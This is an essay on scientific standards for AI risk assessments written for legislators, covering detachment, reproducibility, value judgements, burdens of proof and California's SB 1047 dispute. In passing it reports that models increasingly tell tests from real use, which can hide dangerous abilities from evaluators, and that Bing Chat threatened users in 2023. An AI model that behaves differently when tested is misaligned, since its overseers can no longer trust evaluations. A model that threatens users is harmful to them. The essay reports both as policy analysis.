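# Scientific standards for AI risk assessments written for legislators

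## Who asks for AI risk assessments and what standards apply to them

An AI risk assessment is a report on the harm that AI systems could do, how likely that harm is, and how good the evidence for it is. Companies and academics write some of these reports on their own initiative. Governments, legislatures and international bodies commission others because they have to make law or policy, and they expect these reports to be detached, objective and replicable. Official rules in the United States and Britain already cover most of what those words mean, but the definitions do not all agree, and the older rules long predate today's AI systems.

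Commissioned assessments come in four main kinds. International syntheses review existing research for many governments, as the second *International AI Safety Report* does (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Private firms write consultancy reports under government contracts, such as Gladstone AI's 2024 action plan on advanced AI for the US State Department. Legislatures' research offices write analyses for legislators, such as the 2025 analysis of the environmental and human effects of generative AI by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). State evaluators test AI models themselves and report the results, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation did in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

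The research offices work in different ways. The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, works only for Congress and does not recommend policies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is an auditor that makes recommendations, mostly to government agencies. It also writes technology assessments, which a separate Office of Technology Assessment did until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology is known for briefings of a few pages, which outside experts review. In Germany, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology runs the Bundestag's technology assessment office, and a parliamentary committee decides what it studies.

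### What legislators need

Legislators lack the time and expertise that other readers of AI risk assessments have. A ministry usually has scientists on staff and only one minister to serve, and it can often wait months for an answer. Scientists write for colleagues who know the field and can spot a weak method. A legislator, however, may need an answer before a hearing next week, and the aide who reads the report probably covers health and transport as well. Nobody in the office can rerun a test of an AI model, so the report has to make clear how far to trust each finding.

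The harder requirement is that members of opposed parties, who will quote the report against each other, must all be able to use it. If one side can show that the report leans towards a policy, it loses its value in the debate even where its findings are right. This is the practical reason for rules that can look fussy, such as the Congressional Research Service's refusal to make recommendations. These needs also conflict, because outside review persuades hostile readers but slows the report down.

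### Detachment, and the 1983 split between assessment and management

Detachment means reaching findings without regard to which policy they would support. Objectivity is a standard for the findings themselves, which must be accurate, completely presented and not slanted by anyone's interests or preferences. Even a perfectly detached author will write a report that is not objective if they miss half the literature. A committed campaigner can write an accurate report, although readers will have more trouble believing it.

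The classic rule on detachment came out of disputes over chemicals in the 1970s and early 1980s, when US agencies made bitterly contested decisions on saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Some critics wanted to take the science away from the regulators altogether, and Congress asked for a study of the idea. The result was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often called the Red Book (National Research Council, *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment*, 1994). The 1983 report distinguished risk assessment, which uses the facts to define the health effects of exposure to a hazard, from risk management, which weighs the policy options and picks one, taking account of cost, engineering and politics.

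In the committee's scheme, an assessment has up to four steps. In the first three, the assessor asks whether a chemical causes a given harm, how the probability of harm changes with the dose, and how much people are exposed to it. The last step, risk characterisation, describes the nature and often the size of the resulting risk, with its uncertainty.

The Red Book committee recognized that risk assessment involves policy choices, though people often remember its report as claiming that assessment is pure fact and management is pure policy. The committee pointed out that the data are incomplete at each step, so the assessor has to choose how to fill the gaps. For example, someone who knows the effects of a chemical at high doses must pick a mathematical model to estimate its effects at low doses, and the evidence may not show which model is right. The committee called such choices "risk assessment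 policy" and blamed part of the controversy on people confusing them with the choice of what to regulate.

The committee also declined to recommend moving assessment into a separate organisation. It compared arrangements at four agencies and found no clear advantage for any of them, though it acknowledged that the agencies differed too much for a clean comparison. Its stronger argument was that the basic problem was sparse and uncertain knowledge, which reorganisation would not fix. Separation would also make assessors slower to respond to the regulators who needed their reports. The committee instead recommended a clear conceptual distinction between assessing risks and deciding how to regulate them, independent scientific review of major assessments, and a written statement of why assessors chose each method for bridging gaps in the data. It also wanted agencies to share "inference guidelines",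 which set those methods in advance.

AI assessors face the same gaps. They can measure a model's score on a set of test questions about viruses, but they have to infer how much the model would help a real person make a virus, and the field has no settled guideline for doing so. Two careful teams can start from the same score and report very different risks because one chose a cautious rule and the other a lenient one, even if neither made a factual mistake. Legislators can account for this difference if both teams say which rule they chose.

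### Objectivity and reproducibility in the 2002 guidelines

The next standard comes from the Information Quality Act, the common name for section 515 of a spending act. In it, Congress told the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set quality rules for information that federal agencies give to the public. OMB's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002) divide objectivity into presentation and substance. Agencies must present information accurately, clearly, completely, without bias and in its proper context. They should also identify their sources and, for scientific work, the supporting data and models, so that readers can judge whether to question the sources. For the substance to be objective, the results must come from sound statistical and research methods.

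OMB presumes that a study is objective if it has passed formal, independent, external peer review, but a challenger can rebut that presumption. Some commenters on the draft had objected that peer review does not establish whether anyone can reproduce a result. When an agency organises the review, it should expect reviewers to disclose their funding and any policy positions they have taken on the subject.

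Stricter duties apply to "influential" information, which has a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private decisions. A federal assessment of AI risk that feeds into legislation would almost certainly qualify. Influential information must be reproducible. For analytic results, this means that an independent analyst who applies the same methods to the same data would get similar results, within an acceptable margin that shrinks as the stakes rise. The requirement does not mean that someone must repeat the original experiment first.

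Two other provisions are important for AI. When trade secrets or privacy prevent agencies from making data public, they must run especially rigorous robustness checks, document them, and still disclose the data sources, methods and assumptions. This will usually be the case for AI, because companies hold much of the evidence. Agencies that analyse risks to health, safety or the environment must also adopt or adapt the principles that Congress wrote for drinking water in 1996. Those principles call for a central estimate of the risk, upper and lower bounds, the significant uncertainties, and the peer-reviewed studies that support the estimate as well as those that don't.

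However, the guidelines have large gaps. They apply to executive agencies but not to Congress's own research offices. They cover a contractor's report if the agency orders or approves its release, or circulates it in a way that suggests agreement. If the contractor alone decides what to publish, the guidelines do not apply, though the report may still reach legislators. Their definition of information also excludes opinions that an agency clearly labels as opinions, which is a problem because AI risk assessment relies heavily on expert judgement.

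A later OMB memorandum required agencies to write their own definitions of influential information, according to The Wildlife Society's *New White House policy targets federal agency science use*. The U.S. House of Representatives has also passed *H.R. 6329*, which would require agencies to rely on the best reasonably available evidence that is fit for its purpose.

### Two words that officials define in opposite ways

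The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a study directed by Congress, defined replicability as a separate standard, which OMB had not done. The committee had found that scientific fields used "reproducibility" and "replicability" in contradictory ways, and it wanted one pair of definitions for all of science. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2025) later gave federal agencies a different pair, which NIH's *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025) repeated for medical research.

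| | Reproducibility | Replicability |
|---|---|---|
| OMB | Same data and identical methods give similar results | No separate definition |
| National Academies | Same data, code and conditions give consistent results | New studies of the same question, each with its own data, give consistent results |
| OSTP | Independent researchers test a hypothesis by several methods and reach consistent results | The same experiment under the same conditions gives the same result |

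OSTP's meanings are roughly the reverse of the National Academies'. Suppose an evaluator asks an AI model a thousand dangerous questions and reports that it refused 90 per cent of them. In the National Academies' sense, a second team tests reproducibility if it counts the refusals again from the saved answers, and replicates the finding if it writes a thousand new questions and still finds about 90 per cent. The recount catches arithmetic errors and doubtful scoring, but only new questions can show whether the first set was unusual. Either check could satisfy a contract that only demands "reproducible" results, so the drafters should specify which one they mean. The National Academies' definitions are more useful for AI work because they distinguish the cheaper recount from the more expensive test with new questions.

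The National Academies also warned against relying too heavily on replicating single studies. They argued that reviewing all the evidence on a question is often a better way to gain confidence. This supports the international synthesis as a format, provided the studies are chosen and weighed fairly.

### The "gold standard" order of 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which sets nine requirements for federal science. The work must be reproducible, transparent, collaborative across disciplines, and free of conflicts of interest. Researchers must report errors and uncertainty, question their findings and assumptions, frame hypotheses that a test could refute, submit their work to unbiased peer review, and treat negative results as valuable. Agencies must also publish the data and models behind influential information, including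 source code, as far as law and confidentiality allow.

Few scientists would dispute that list, but another of the order's rules could matter more to AI risk. Under that rule, employees should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires it or where the scenarios are otherwise pertinent to the agency's action. Trump complained about worst-case projections for right whales and the climate, but assessments of catastrophic AI risk also deal with unlikely scenarios by nature. Under OSTP's guidance, agencies should also discourage extrapolation well beyond the data. The word "pertinent" could still allow an agency whose task is to study catastrophes to use such scenarios. An assessment that gives a scenario's likelihood and assumptions is much easier to defend under these rules than one that leads with the worst case.

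The main objection to the order is that a senior appointee, usually one chosen by the president, runs the process for judging alleged violations. That process can lead to corrections of scientific information, and the appointee can refer staff for possible discipline. The appointee may consult scientists when setting up the process but does not have to. *Ruse or Reform?* (Taylor, 2025) quotes two professors, David Michaels and Wendy Wagner, who wrote that the order "officially empowers political appointees to override conclusions" of government scientists. *Trump's call for 'gold standard science' prompts outcry* (Tollefson and Garisto, 2025) reported the same fear among many researchers. *The White House Gutted Science Funding. Now It Wants to 'Correct' Research* (Sengupta, 2025) reported that more than 6,000 people signed an open letter against the order.

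Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, replied that people appointed to represent the public have a duty to help direct research that the public pays for. He accused the critics of caring more about policy outcomes than about procedure. As Taylor observes, he did not directly answer the point about enforcement. His argument works for choosing which research to fund, but much less well for deciding whether a finding is correct, because the appointee has a stake in the policy that the finding helps or hurts, and detachment should exclude that influence. OSTP's guidance on conflicts of interest covers financial, personal and institutional influences but does not mention political ones.

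In *A Response to OSTP Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science*, Lupia, Goodman and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the studies linking smoking to lung cancer might not individually have met all nine tenets, but together they did. They urged agencies to apply the tenets mainly to bodies of converging evidence, and to hold critics of a finding to the same tenets as the researchers who reported it. Both suggestions would help with AI, where a determined opponent could dismiss almost any single study for failing one tenet.

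The record of the order's first year is thin, and interested parties wrote much of it. HHS (2026), the US health department, reports that it revised its integrity policy to support open data, preregistered study plans and the publication of null results. In *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising "Gold Standard" Suppression*, a post on an advocacy group's blog, Gehrke and Pacenza (2026) charge that agencies have used the standard to justify removing scientific information from public view. Much of the government's AI work may be exempt from the order. Each agency head has sole discretion over whether it applies to national security functions, which can easily include research on AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons. The order does not cover Congress's research offices.

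### The British rules

Britain's standards are spread over several documents. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) is the main guide to producing good analysis for government, and its first edition followed a review of how departments used models. A short test called RIGOUR accompanies it. According to the UK government's *Quality assuring analysis*, good analysis is repeatable, independent, grounded in reality and objective; analysts understand and manage its uncertainty, and its results address the original question robustly. The last criterion deserves more attention, since a report can meet all the others without answering the question legislators asked.

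The UK government's 2010 *Principles of scientific advice to government* applies to outside experts. Ministers should respect the academic freedom of independent advisers, and advisers should respect the government's democratic mandate. This is a gentler answer to the issue Kratsios raised, since it leaves decisions to politicians and findings to scientists. The principles do not cover civil servants who give scientific advice, who follow other codes. A professor on an advisory committee and a government employee who tests AI models may therefore reach the same finding under different rules.

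### The evidence dilemma

Assessors can mostly meet these standards better by taking more time, because more data, another review or a second study will nearly always improve an assessment. But AI changes while they work. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to interpret. Legislators who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

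In 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted without proof of the danger, but their safeguards are fairly easy to remove later, and a statute is harder to undo. Legislators who wait for stronger evidence may not get it, however, because models have become better at telling a test from real use, and a dangerous ability could go undetected in further tests.

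An assessment cannot remove the dilemma, but it can better inform the choice if assessors separate what they know from what they suspect. They should also state what further evidence would settle the matter and roughly when it might be available.

Legislators will soon need many AI risk assessments. Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. During the campaign, candidates of both parties talked about AI's effects on jobs and electricity bills, and about children's use of chatbots. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before, although President Trump would still have to sign it. Sponsors of such a bill will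 therefore want evidence that both a Democratic committee and a Republican White House can accept.

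## Value judgements and the standard of proof

A detached assessor leaves the choice of policy to legislators, but still has to decide how much evidence is enough before calling a risk real. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether anyone can decide that without making a value judgement. Defenders of the "value-free ideal" accept that moral and political values influence what scientists study and what society does with the results, but want to keep those values out of the findings. Their critics rely mostly on "inductive risk", the chance of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a claim. The two mistakes harm different people, so someone has to judge which is worse. In 2024 this became a practical question in California, where opponents of a bill on AI catastrophes objected that there was too little evidence of the danger.

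### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this judgement depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want very strong evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but would accept much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Statisticians face the same choice when they set a significance level. A test at the common 5 per cent level will find an effect about one time in twenty when there is none, and mathematics alone cannot show that 5 per cent is the right level.

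Rudner's argument applies even to the best scientist imaginable, who still has to decide when to stop asking for more evidence. He thought the usual arguments against value-free science, which appeal to personal prejudice, were weak because its defenders can answer that good scientists try to suppress their prejudices.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine in which tests have found no active virus. A doctor wants to give it to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, and the hypothesis that the batch is free of active virus does not specify who will receive it. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe therefore imposes one standard on both users. The strictest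 standard would be too strict for anyone with less at stake. Jeffrey wanted the scientist to tell both users the probability that the batch is free of active virus and let each decide whether to use it.

A single report to a legislature may inform decisions that require different standards of proof. One committee may be considering a rule requiring companies to report accidents, while another is considering a ban on releasing certain models. The ban needs much better evidence, so a single verdict of "proven" or "unproven" cannot serve both committees.

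Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who assigns a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the figure is right. Jeffrey answered that the scientist need not accept that hypothesis either, which is hard to reconcile with the need to write a number in the report. He conceded that this was one of the strongest objections to his view. He also admitted that his account did not resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without probabilities. Still, reporting probabilities makes the problem smaller. If an assessor writes 3 per cent where 4 would have been a better estimate, most readers will make the same decision, whereas a wrong verdict could easily reverse that decision.

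### How small a probability can justify action

Suppose a measure costs C and fully averts a loss L, which would otherwise happen with probability p. A legislature that takes the measure pays C for certain. If it does nothing, it loses L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its average loss is p × L. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C, which is the same as

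p > C / L.

The table uses invented figures to show how much the threshold depends on the size of the loss.

| Cost of the measure (C) | Loss it averts (L) | Acting pays when the probability exceeds | Average loss from doing nothing, if the probability is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 billion | 1% | $3 billion |
| $1 billion | $10 billion | 10% | $0.3 billion |

Suppose an analyst estimates the probability at 3 per cent and reports that the risk is "not established". Most legislators will take this as a reason not to act. That happens to be the cheaper choice if the loss would be $10 billion, but if it would be $100 billion, they will save $1 billion and take on an average loss of $3 billion. The analyst has in effect judged that the measure is not worth its cost, perhaps without noticing and without estimating either the cost or the loss. An analyst who calls the same 3 per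 cent "a serious threat that demands action" has made the opposite judgement. If the report gives the 3 per cent instead, legislators can weigh the cost against the loss themselves, using their own estimates of C and L.

The formula needs adjusting in practice, because few measures avert a whole loss. If this one averted only a quarter of the $100 billion, the threshold would rise to 4 per cent and a 3 per cent risk would no longer justify it. Experts also disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. If their estimates ran from 0.5 to 6 per cent, the decision about the $100 billion loss would depend on which expert was right, but the $10 billion loss would not justify the measure on any of the estimates, because all of them are below the 10 per cent threshold. An assessor can tell legislators this without recommending anything.

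How cautious to be is also a question for legislators, because average losses in dollars may be the wrong thing to compare. Jeffrey noted that a person of moderate means can be right to accept a bet when the stake is one dollar and wrong to accept it at the same odds when the stake is a thousand. A country might likewise pay more than the formula implies to avoid a loss from which it could not recover. The minimax rule is the extreme version of this caution. People who follow it choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, so in this example they would adopt the measure whenever C is smaller than L, however unlikely the loss. Jeffrey thought minimax was far too cautious as a general rule but sensible for some decisions, though he admitted he could not say which.

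### Values in the earlier steps of a study

Jeffrey's reply covers only the end of a study, when the scientist reports a result. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, pointed out that scientists also risk errors when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Her main example is a two-year study of rats given dioxin, which toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Regulators relied heavily on its slides of rat liver. Pathologists read the slides from the female rats three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry. They counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree and settled the classifications by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin standard after that reading.

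A pathologist who counts every borderline slide as cancer-free will miss some cancers, which makes dioxin look safer than it is and may expose the public to more of it. Counting them all as cancer makes needless costs for industry more likely. The usual remedy is not to tell the pathologists which dose each rat received. That could not fully work here, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the rats' livers, and most of the borderline cases came from those rats.

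The study's small size also left its results open to interpretation. Each dose group had only 50 female rats, so the researchers could not have detected a rise in cancer of one percentage point. They found no significant effect at the lowest dose, either because the dose was safe or because the study was too small to show the harm. More rats would have reduced both kinds of error, but a two-year study with 200 rats cost about $3 million.

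AI evaluators also have to judge borderline cases. Suppose a model answers a question about a toxin with correct textbook chemistry but leaves out the one step that is hard to get right. Graders who count this as dangerous help will rate the model as more dangerous than graders who don't, and a legislator who sees only the final percentage cannot tell that they made a choice. Definitions raise a similar difficulty. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) extends the inductive-risk argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most tasks. An assessor who uses a narrow definition of AGI may find that it is nearly here, while one who uses a demanding definition may find from the same evidence that it is decades away.

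Scientists might try to avoid these value judgements by estimating the uncertainty in each choice and carrying it through to the final figure. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas gives two reasons why this cannot entirely succeed. First, the size of the uncertainty is sometimes unknown. For example, epidemiologists often take causes of death from death certificates, and nobody knows how unreliable these are for some rare cancers. Second, an estimate of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so someone has to decide whether it is good enough, as Rudner argued about probabilities.

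Scientists also cannot easily pass these judgements to others. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists realised that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe calculated that the chance was tiny. As Douglas observes, few people outside Los Alamos could have thought of the danger, let alone checked it. AI assessors often similarly depend on the few people who built a model.

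Douglas argues that values can help determine how much evidence to require, but must never take the place of evidence. She calls this "detached objectivity". Assessors lose it if they demand more proof of a finding only because it would help a bill they oppose. A commissioned assessment can meet this standard. Assessors may set a burden of proof with the consequences of errors in mind, provided that they do so before they see the results, tell readers what it is, and apply it to unwelcome findings as well. The "inference guidelines" that the National Research Council's committee wanted in 1983 would help them do this.

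Assessors also need to say which error they are guarding against. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls for "very conservative inference" in AI safety research, but "conservative" can mean opposite things. A conservative scientist is usually slow to claim an effect, and so would be slow to call a model dangerous, whereas a conservative engineer is slow to call a bridge safe. The paper describes the mission of AI safety research as preventing harm, which suggests the engineer's meaning, but a legislator could easily assume the scientist's.

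### Hedged claims

The philosopher Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can preserve the value-free ideal by hedging, as Ward and Creel (2024) recount in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*. When data are ambiguous, scientists can report both readings instead of choosing one. They can give a range, run several models, or put a doubtful assumption into an "if" clause. When they know very little, they can say so. In Betz's view, scientists can weaken a claim in these ways until it is as certain as the fact that coal burns. The risk of error is then too small to matter, so they no longer have to judge which error would be worse.

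Betz took the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as his model. The Panel instructs its authors to fit the form of each statement to what they know, from admitting that they understand a process poorly to giving a full probability distribution. Betz's motive was democratic, as he believed that elected representatives should set a society's goals and that experts who slip their own values into the findings take some of that power away.

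Hedging a claim until it is almost certain makes it less informative. It is almost certainly true that AI could contribute to a pandemic, but a legislator can do very little with that statement. A probability range of 0 to 90 per cent would be equally safe and useless. How far scientists hedge depends on how they compare the harm of misleading legislators with the harm of telling them nothing. Ward and Creel find Betz's defence of the value-free ideal unconvincing, but they support hedging on political grounds because it can turn a scientific claim into a reason that people with different values can share, as legislators from opposed parties need to do.

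A report's format can also force a value judgement. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for people who advise policymakers. If a report uses a fixed scale of words, and an adviser's estimate falls near the line between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", the adviser has to pick one and can reasonably consider which mistake would do more damage.

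Most specialists now reject the value-free ideal, although Brown points out that not all do. They disagree more about what should replace it. Stamenkovic (2024) would keep outside values to a minimum when scientists accept claims, without trying to exclude them. Badano argues in *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries* that scientific advisers have a moral duty to follow public reason, which means relying on considerations that citizens with different outlooks can accept. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, would have advisers state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and offer several policy packages for different goals.

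Carrier's idea of separate premises is the easiest for a legislature to use. An assessor could write that a 3 per cent risk is above the break-even point if the loss would be $100 billion, and below it if the loss would be $10 billion. This keeps Jeffrey's division of labour and Betz's "if" clause, but accepts that a report cannot be entirely free of values. Douglas's point about earlier choices still applies, because the wording of a report's conclusions cannot undo those choices. Assessors can only disclose the choices that matter most and show how different ones would change the result.

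### California's dispute over missing evidence

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener on the largest AI models, mainly those that cost more than $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of such harm.

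Zoe Lofgren and several other Californian members of Congress wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, to oppose the bill. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes their letter as finding "little scientific evidence of harm" of the kind the bill addressed. The members also feared unintended consequences for American competitiveness. Newsom vetoed the bill that September and wrote that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether people were using them in risky settings.

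The members of Congress were right that no AI model had caused mass casualties, but for such a new technology that is weak evidence of safety. If a disaster had a 3 per cent chance of happening each year, there would still be about a 91 per cent chance of three consecutive years without one. Before vetoing the bill for lack of evidence, a decision maker also needs some idea of what it would cost and how much harm it would prevent. That calculation should include both the concern about competitiveness and the size of the possible catastrophe.

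After the veto, Newsom turned to a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. In June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which did not support or oppose any bill. They counted observed harms as evidence, but also modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, including tobacco. They recommended more openness from AI companies, risk assessments by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

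Wiener's next bill, SB 53, included several of these ideas, and Newsom signed it in September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Large developers must now report serious safety incidents to the state and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They may not retaliate against employees who warn of such risks. The law does not ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models or require outside audits. Nobody had proved the catastrophic risks during that year, but the new bill was much less burdensome for companies, and a less burdensome measure needs a lower probability of disaster to justify it.

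### Calls for evidence and the tobacco comparison

The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues made an academic version of the case for waiting in a 2024 web article. In the passage that Casper and colleagues quote, they asked that risks "meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy", though they did not oppose all regulation. The formula above supports this, since a more expensive measure needs a higher probability to justify it if the loss stays the same. People misapply the principle when they hold cheap measures to the same high standard or ignore how large the loss could be.

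Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased, so a legislature that looks only at proven harms will systematically miss others. Companies disclose what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published what had caused it. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure. A good record can also end suddenly. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986.

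Companies even have a legal reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues cite lawyers who warn that an engineer's email about a design fault may later help the company lose a lawsuit. If the people who could produce the evidence have good reasons not to, a legislature that waits for it may wait indefinitely. This is the paper's most persuasive argument because it depends only on ordinary incentives, not on bad faith.

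The tobacco comparison is more provocative. Casper and colleagues print three unlabelled quotations and invite readers to guess who wrote them. One comes from the Lofgren letter, one from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and one from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against climate action. The exercise is effective, but the similar wording proves little, because people with honest doubts would use the same words. By 1965 scientists also had many studies linking smoking to lung cancer, whereas the evidence about AI catastrophes is much thinner. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as one camp.

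The comparison works better as a warning about who gains from delay. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had affiliations with companies such as Meta and Databricks that the article did not disclose. A note from October 2024 acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. Most of the group published a fuller version of their case in July 2025, this time with a list of company roles. In it they accepted that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used uncertainty to hold back policy.

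### Sceptics of existential risk

Some critics think that waiting will never produce the evidence. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who argue that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from AGI are not meaningful because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. In *Debate*, a short article from 2025, the computer scientist Stadelmann called threats to humanity's survival "purely hypothetical" and wrote that they "must not drive current policy". He saw no plausible scientific path to AI that generally surpasses people, and thought that such predictions got most of their attention because the people making them were powerful and visible.

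The lack of past cases is a good reason to distrust any precise figure, but it does not make the right figure zero. A legislature that ignores a risk acts as if its probability were below C / L, the cost of precautions divided by the loss they would prevent. For a loss as large as human extinction, that threshold is extremely low. Sceptics fairly object that the same arithmetic would justify almost any measure against almost any imaginable catastrophe. An assessor therefore needs some evidence that sets this catastrophe apart from the others, such as a tested mechanism or a trend in what models can do.

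Stadelmann's claim that there is no path to such AI is also a technical forecast. Assessors should check it against the rapid progress since he made it, just as they would check a forecast of catastrophe. He does want governments to monitor the evidence on longer-term risks, which requires someone to collect that evidence first.

### Laws that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on packets is process regulation. They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules, but they see it as a reason not to postpone process rules, because these help produce the missing evidence.

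Invented figures show why this can be right even when the danger looks too unlikely to justify a costly measure. If the same $10 billion loss has a probability of 3 per cent, the average loss from doing nothing is $300 million, so the $1 billion measure is not worth its price. But if a $20 million reporting rule would reveal, in time to act, whether the danger is real, the legislature would pay for the measure only in the 3 per cent of cases where it is, at an average cost of $30 million. Including the rule, the average total would be $50 million instead of $300 million. Even if the rule exposed only one real danger in ten, the average total would be $293 million, slightly less than the loss from doing nothing.

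The example assumes that officials read the reports and still have time to respond, which a real legislature could not take for granted. It also needs an estimate of what the rule would cost. Casper and colleagues call the harm from making the wrong companies register their models "practically negligible", but give no figure. They also address the fear that reporting rules will lead to heavier regulation later. If that happens, they argue, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

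They list fifteen goals for rules of this kind, including registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments by developers and by outsiders, incident reports, and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine of the fifteen, and the United States had met one, by setting up a government institute to study AI.

Bommasani's group had reached a similar position by July 2025. Casper and colleagues had criticised the four milestones in the group's 2024 article, which included a taxonomy of risks and research on marginal risk, as too vague to act on. The 2025 version is far more concrete. The group urged policymakers to encourage testing before companies release a model, require more disclosure to the public as well as to governments, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Li, Chayes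 and Cuéllar co-wrote the 2025 version, which helps explain why its proposals resemble the advice they had given California a month earlier.

Both papers therefore support laws that make companies reveal more, and both reject the idea that legislators should do nothing until the evidence is complete. But Casper and colleagues defend rules that apply above a set level of computing power or cost, at least when the rules only require paperwork. Bommasani's group warns against relying entirely on computing power or cost, which are poor guides to danger, and puts more weight on defences that would be useful even without any AI threat, such as better cybersecurity.

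The group's most useful suggestion for assessors is the "if-then" protocol, in which policymakers agree in advance how they will respond to particular evidence. People who disagree about when that evidence will appear, or whether it ever will, can still agree on the response. For example, a legislature could use the C / L formula to decide now that it will adopt a $1 billion measure against a $100 billion loss once the estimated probability passes 1 per cent. Supporters and opponents of the measure would then have a strong reason to argue about who makes the estimate, since it would determine whether the measure is adopted.

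## Choosing the mandate, the authors and the funding

People find it hard to agree on who should have made an estimate once it exists, because each side already knows which answer it wants. Whoever commissions an assessment can settle much of that argument in advance. The commissioner chooses the question, scope and authors, arranges the funding, and decides which office will run the project and who has final say over the text. These choices differed greatly in three recent cases: the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the scientific panel on AI that the United Nations set up in 2025, and the report that the US State Department bought from the consultancy Gladstone AI.

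### How the question limits the answer

The question a committee asks can slant a report even if every sentence in the report is true. If the committee asks how AI could help terrorists, an honest assessor will list dangers. The committee hasn't asked how AI might help the police, or how much terrorists could already do with a search engine. If it asks instead how AI changes the risk of terrorism, it will get a more balanced report from the same literature. One way to check a question is to see whether "hardly at all" would be a complete answer. Gladstone produced an action plan, a format in which it would be odd to recommend no action.

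The choice of scope has similar effects. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 Safety Report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. They made the change because careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and because the UN's panel would cover the broader concerns. Both reasons are sensible, and a footnote lists the dropped topics. But a legislator who reads only the 2026 edition could easily conclude that experts have stopped worrying about bias.

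The UN panel has a much wider remit, covering the opportunities and impacts of AI as well as its risks. But the remit excludes military uses, so legislators who want an assessment of autonomous weapons will need another source.

### The Safety Report and its chair

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared account of the science. Britain then commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to the government's notice on the *International AI Safety Report* (2024). A minister appointed him directly and later extended the appointment by a year.

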